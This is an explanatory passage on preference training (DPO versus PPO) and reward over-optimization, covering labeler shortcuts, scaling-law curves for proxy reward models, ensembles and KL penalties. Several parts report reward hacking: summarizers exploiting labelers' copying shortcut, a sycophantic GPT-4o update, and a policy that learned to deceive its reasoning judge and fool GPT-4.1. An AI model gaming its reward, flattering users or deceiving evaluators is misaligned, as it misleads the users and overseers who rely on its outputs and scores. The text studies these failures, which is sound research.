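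In Pang and colleagues' experiments, doubling the number of pairs from the original model raised GSM8K accuracy from 73.1% to 74.8%. A second round of training with pairs from the updated model instead raised it to 78.0%, and accuracy reached 81.6% after four rounds. Much of the gap between DPO and PPO may therefore depend on which version of the model generated the answers. The *MaPPO* result described earlier, in which training on fresh comparisons beat RLOO, fits this explanation.

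DPO can also be hard to run. Çağatan and Akgün could not reproduce its published results on HH-RLHF. In a second implementation, DPO failed to beat SFT, and its results varied widely between runs.

### Where each method fits

DPO suits a developer who has a fixed set of good comparisons and limited computing power, because it requires no sampling during training and has fewer networks to tune. PPO and similar methods make more sense when a reliable reward is available for new answers, since they can also learn from prompts that nobody has ranked. Online DPO samples and scores answers during training, as PPO does, so it needs more computing power than ordinary DPO.

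Meta chose DPO for Llama 3. *LLMs4All* (2025) reports that Meta had also tried PPO and found that DPO needed less computation at large scale and performed better. Ivison and colleagues found that PPO performed better, but by less than a point, and a different model or better tuning could easily reverse that result.

In 2026, reinforcement learning is the dominant training method for tasks that software can check, where new answers are easy to score. DPO remains a standard option in open tools for training on preferences. Leading labs don't publish enough for outsiders to know which loss they now apply to human comparisons.

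## What happens when the reward is optimized too far

All these methods raise a number that stands in for people's preferences, either a reward model's score or DPO's implicit reward. If training continues long enough, the number can keep rising while people like the answers less, which researchers call over-optimization. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well only on its training examples. An over-optimized policy also earns high scores on new prompts, but those scores no longer track what people want.

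A high score can mislead because the reward model mispredicts what labelers would choose, or because it correctly predicts choices that labelers base on a shortcut. A more accurate reward model reduces the first problem, but it passes the shortcut on to the policy at least as reliably.

### When labelers take shortcuts

The summarizers that Ziegler and colleagues trained on 60,000 comparisons copied whole sentences 71% of the time from Reddit posts and 98% of the time from news articles. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. But they preferred just the first three sentences of the text to the summarizers' output 55% of the time for posts and 60% for articles.

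Labelers had some reason to prefer copied summaries. They had instructions to penalize inaccuracy but none about copying, and a copied sentence usually stays true. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, the copying policy was accurate on 26 posts and 29 articles. A model with only supervised training, which paraphrased and often mixed up names, was accurate on 8 posts and 19 articles. But accuracy alone doesn't easily explain why labelers also preferred copying to human-written summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labelers mainly checked for copying because it was quick. If so, more comparisons from the same labelers would only have strengthened the policy's tendency to copy.

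The remedy for this kind of error is better labeling. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their work. These labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while Ziegler's labelers did so 46% of the time on Reddit summaries. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Stiennon's labelers chose between two summaries and Ziegler's chose among four.

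In a more recent example, an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely sycophantic. Lambert describes a user who told the model they felt like both a god and a prophet, and the model replied that this was "incredibly powerful". Comparisons can reinforce such behavior if labelers value support and confidence more than accuracy.

### People's preferences rise, then fall

Stiennon and colleagues also measured what happens when a policy exploits the reward model's mistakes. They trained policies against an early version of their reward model, using a range of KL coefficients to vary the strength of optimization, then asked labelers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but as optimization grew stronger, labelers' preference for them fell further below the reward model's predictions. Eventually, the higher the predicted preference,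 the less labelers preferred the summaries.

One of these policies reached a divergence of 250 from the supervised model. Over a 48-token summary, that would make a typical token about 180 times as likely under the policy as under the supervised model. Few developers would let a policy drift that far, but the decline began at smaller divergences.

Rewards that aren't learned can have this problem too. Stiennon and colleagues also selected summaries by ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they selected with a reward model.

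### A large reward model in place of people

Tracing such curves in detail with human judgments would cost too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the labelers with a "gold" reward model of six billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labeled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons.

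The team then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score. They did this with PPO, without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted these curves to the gold reward R:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- PPO: R = d(α − β log d)

One unit of reward is one standard deviation of the gold scores, and the starting policy has a reward of 0. The coefficient α describes the early gain, and β describes the loss that later overtakes it. This β is unrelated to the KL coefficient. For best-of-n, the standard formula for the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 for the best of four. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The PPO curve can't be accurate near the start of training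 because its slope there is infinite.

The reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, this is at d = α/(2β), where the reward is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/(2β), the position of the peak, as the maximum reward.) For PPO, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the reward is βd.

The paper plots its coefficients without printing their values, so the ones here are only illustrative. With α at 0.3 and β at 0.1, the PPO curve peaks at d = e² = 7.39, a divergence of about 55:

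| KL divergence | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 0.58 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.70 |
| 200 | 14.1 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 20.0 | 0.01 |

The curve is flat near its peak, so a developer who stops at a divergence of 100 instead of 55 loses little. By 400, the policy is no better than when it started. For best-of-n, an α of 0.6 and a β of 0.15 put the peak at a divergence of 4, which means choosing from about 147 answers. With those values, choosing from 22,000 answers would be no better than choosing from six.

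### Why the square root of KL appears

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a helpful and harmless assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback*, had already found that the reward model's score rose roughly in a straight line with the square root of the KL divergence. The formula for the best penalized policy explains why. When the KL coefficient is large, the policy shifts only slightly toward high scores. Halving the coefficient then doubles the gain in score but quadruples the divergence, so

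gain ≈ σ √(2 × KL)

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores under the reference model. In the running example, with equal starting probabilities, σ is 1.118. A KL coefficient of 1 gave a divergence of 0.44, for which this formula predicts a gain of 1.05. The actual gain was 0.99.

The straight line is not always accurate, even for the reward model's own score. A model that always writes A has a divergence of 1.39. The formula predicts a gain of 1.86, but the score can rise by only 1.5 because no answer scores above 2. Gao and colleagues found that their proxy scores curved away from a straight line early in training, and that a straight line predicted the later scores poorly.

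As training raises the reward model's score, that score may stop reflecting people's preferences. Bai and colleagues tested this by splitting their comparisons in half and training a reward model on each half. According to Lambert, after about 150,000 samples, gains on the reward model used to train the language model stopped carrying over to the other. The test can miss errors that both reward models share, such as those learned from a shortcut common among the labelers.

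### Why the true reward falls instead of leveling off

Random errors in the reward model can't explain the decline. Suppose each proxy score is the true score plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed around zero. The expected true score is then the proxy score multiplied by

variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

If the true reward has a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of 0.5, a proxy score of 3 implies an expected true score of 2, and a proxy score of 6 implies an expected true score of 4. On average, a third of each gain in the proxy score is error, but the true reward keeps rising.

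The true reward falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as the policy moves toward answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Gao and colleagues use length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher even when the extra words no longer help.

One prompt in the paper was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest among ten answers. The highest-scoring answer among 100 was about a tornado. It raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score dropped from 0.48 to −0.34. The highest-scoring answer among 30,000 was about a pothole, and its gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's, though few people would call it a better answer. The paper's curves are smooth because they average over many prompts,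 and the gold score, which stands in for the truth, is only the output of another reward model.

### What moves the peak

With larger reward models, the peak came later and was higher. In the PPO runs, α stayed about the same as the reward model grew, while β shrank steadily. The peak is very sensitive to β. In the illustrative curve, reducing β from 0.10 to 0.09 moves the peak from a divergence of 55 to 106 and raises the reward there from 0.74 to 0.93.

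More comparisons helped too, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Training on 8,000 different comparisons improved the gold reward, but going through the same 2,000 four times didn't.

Surprisingly, a larger policy did not over-optimize sooner. A six-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same divergence. The optimization method mattered more than policy size. PPO diverged far more than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a divergence that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

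Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the peak should depend on the number of comparisons, M. Their model treats the true scores of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and a policy can't knowingly choose a good answer that no comparison covers. The highest of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Combining this with the limit set by the divergence K gives

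gain ≤ σ √(2 × min[K, log(1 + 2pM)])

where p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 0.001 and M is 300,000, the logarithm is 6.4. Any divergence beyond 6.4 then can't raise this limit, and it risks over-optimization.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For every proxy size, the peak gold reward followed the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. This explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels were free of noise, and the fit was still fairly good when random noise reversed a third of them. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well, so the exact shape remains uncertain. Returns diminish quickly under either form. Under the square-root form, going from 300,000 comparisons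 to three million would add less than a third of the gain from 600 to 300,000.

These experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool, without training a policy or asking people to judge the answers. PPO needs much more KL divergence to optimize the reward by the same amount, so the formula can't serve as a KL budget for PPO.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Judges that write out their reasoning seem to remove the decline, but only if the gold judge's scores are right. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used the open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 models learned to reproduce its scores, either directly or after writing out their reasoning. These smaller judges then supplied the rewards for training policies with GRPO.

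Policies trained with the direct judges again kept earning higher rewards while their gold scores started to fall, even when the judge had 14 billion parameters. But a reasoning judge with only four billion parameters produced a policy with very high gold scores. A static test of agreement with the gold judge would not have predicted this gap, because after fine-tuning the two kinds of judge differed much less on that test.

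When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the policy had learned to deceive the gold judge instead of helping the user. The answers also fooled GPT-4.1, the usual judge for the Arena-Hard benchmark. The policy, built on Llama-3.1-8B, won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above much stronger models. The researchers had already added a rule against such answers to the judge's instructions.

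The higher gold score is therefore not evidence that people's actual preference for the outputs peaks later in optimization. The advantage also depended on training the small judge on the gold judge's written reasoning, which may have passed on the gold judge's weaknesses. Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their curves might break down once policies could actively manipulate a reward model, and here an eight-billion-parameter policy manipulated a judge many times its size.

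### Fresh comparisons during training

If the reward model fails on unfamiliar answers, the natural remedy is to have people compare the answers that the policy now writes. Ziegler and colleagues did this, retraining their reward model 19 times during each run as new labels arrived. On summaries, labelers preferred the resulting policy to one trained with 60,000 labels that covered only the original model's answers, by 64% to 36% on Reddit posts and 65% to 35% on news. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit posts, which doesn't match its detailed results.) On the style tasks, with 5,000 labels, fresh comparisons made no clear difference. Labelers preferred the policy trained with them 50% of the time for positive text and 52% for descriptive text.

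The summary results are noisier than they look. On Reddit posts, the policy trained on 60,000 fresh labels lost to one trained on 30,000 by 60% to 40%, which suggests chance differences between runs were large. Fresh labels also had to arrive during training, which made quality control harder, and the team blames this difficulty for its failure to catch the copying. It recommended collecting comparisons in large batches between training runs, as Stiennon and colleagues later did.

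Gao and colleagues used their PPO curve to estimate what repeated labeling could achieve. If a policy covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the gold reward becomes

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

With the illustrative coefficients and a total distance of 7.39, four stages would raise the reward from 0.74 to 1.76. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage and that the distances can be added together. The team did not test it, and it can't hold for arbitrarily many stages.

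### Ensembles, bounded rewards and length

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and uses the average or the lowest score. Suppose three models give answer A scores of 2.0, 1.8 and 2.1, and give answer C scores of 0, −0.2 and 3. The third model alone would score C higher. But C's average is 0.93 and its lowest score is −0.2, so A ranks higher under either rule. Neither rule helps if all three models make the same mistake, which is likely when they learned from the same labelers. Aouad and colleagues cite two papers as showing that ensembles can reduce the damage. In the subtitle of one, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) state that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

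Bounding the reward, as Fu and colleagues did with the sigmoid, mostly delays the decline without raising the peak much.

Correcting for length in the evaluation can show how much of an improvement is real. For Stiennon's summarizers, length accounted for about a third of the gap between the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model and its supervised counterpart. After the correction, people still preferred the feedback model's summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time, roughly five points less than before. To stop the policy from padding its answers, however, the correction has to be part of training, as in SimPO.

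### Early stopping and the KL penalty

In Gao and colleagues' runs, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early. At any given divergence, the penalty raised only the proxy score, making that score a more misleading measure of the policy's success. These measurements contradict Lambert's claim that a stronger penalty reduces over-optimization at a given divergence, but Gao and colleagues warned that their result might depend heavily on the training settings.

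The penalty can still help by limiting drift. In Çağatan and Akgün's experiments, a 6.9-billion-parameter policy trained with it drifted only slightly and stayed stable. At one billion parameters, they replaced the penalty with a bonus for varied output. Stable runs did about as well without the bonus as with it, and the bonus rose in the runs that over-optimized. Varied output can still move away from text that the reward model can score reliably.

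Early stopping requires almost no extra resources, but the developer needs to know when to stop and can't tell from the training reward. People have to compare samples from several points in the run, or a reward model trained on separate comparisons has to score them. Because Gao's two policies peaked at nearly the same divergence, a developer could try to locate the peak with a small policy before training a large one. Two sizes are weak evidence that this would work, so people should still check the large policy's answers.

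### The same decline without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet it shows the same rise and fall. Aouad and colleagues report that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found this inverted U in methods like DPO. DPO's implicit reward is also only a proxy, and longer training can move more probability to answers that nobody ranked.

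Lambert agrees that these methods are prone to over-optimization but thinks the trade-off is easier to manage because a developer can train to a fixed divergence. The developer still has to find the best divergence, and a falling DPO loss is no better a guide to it than a rising reward.
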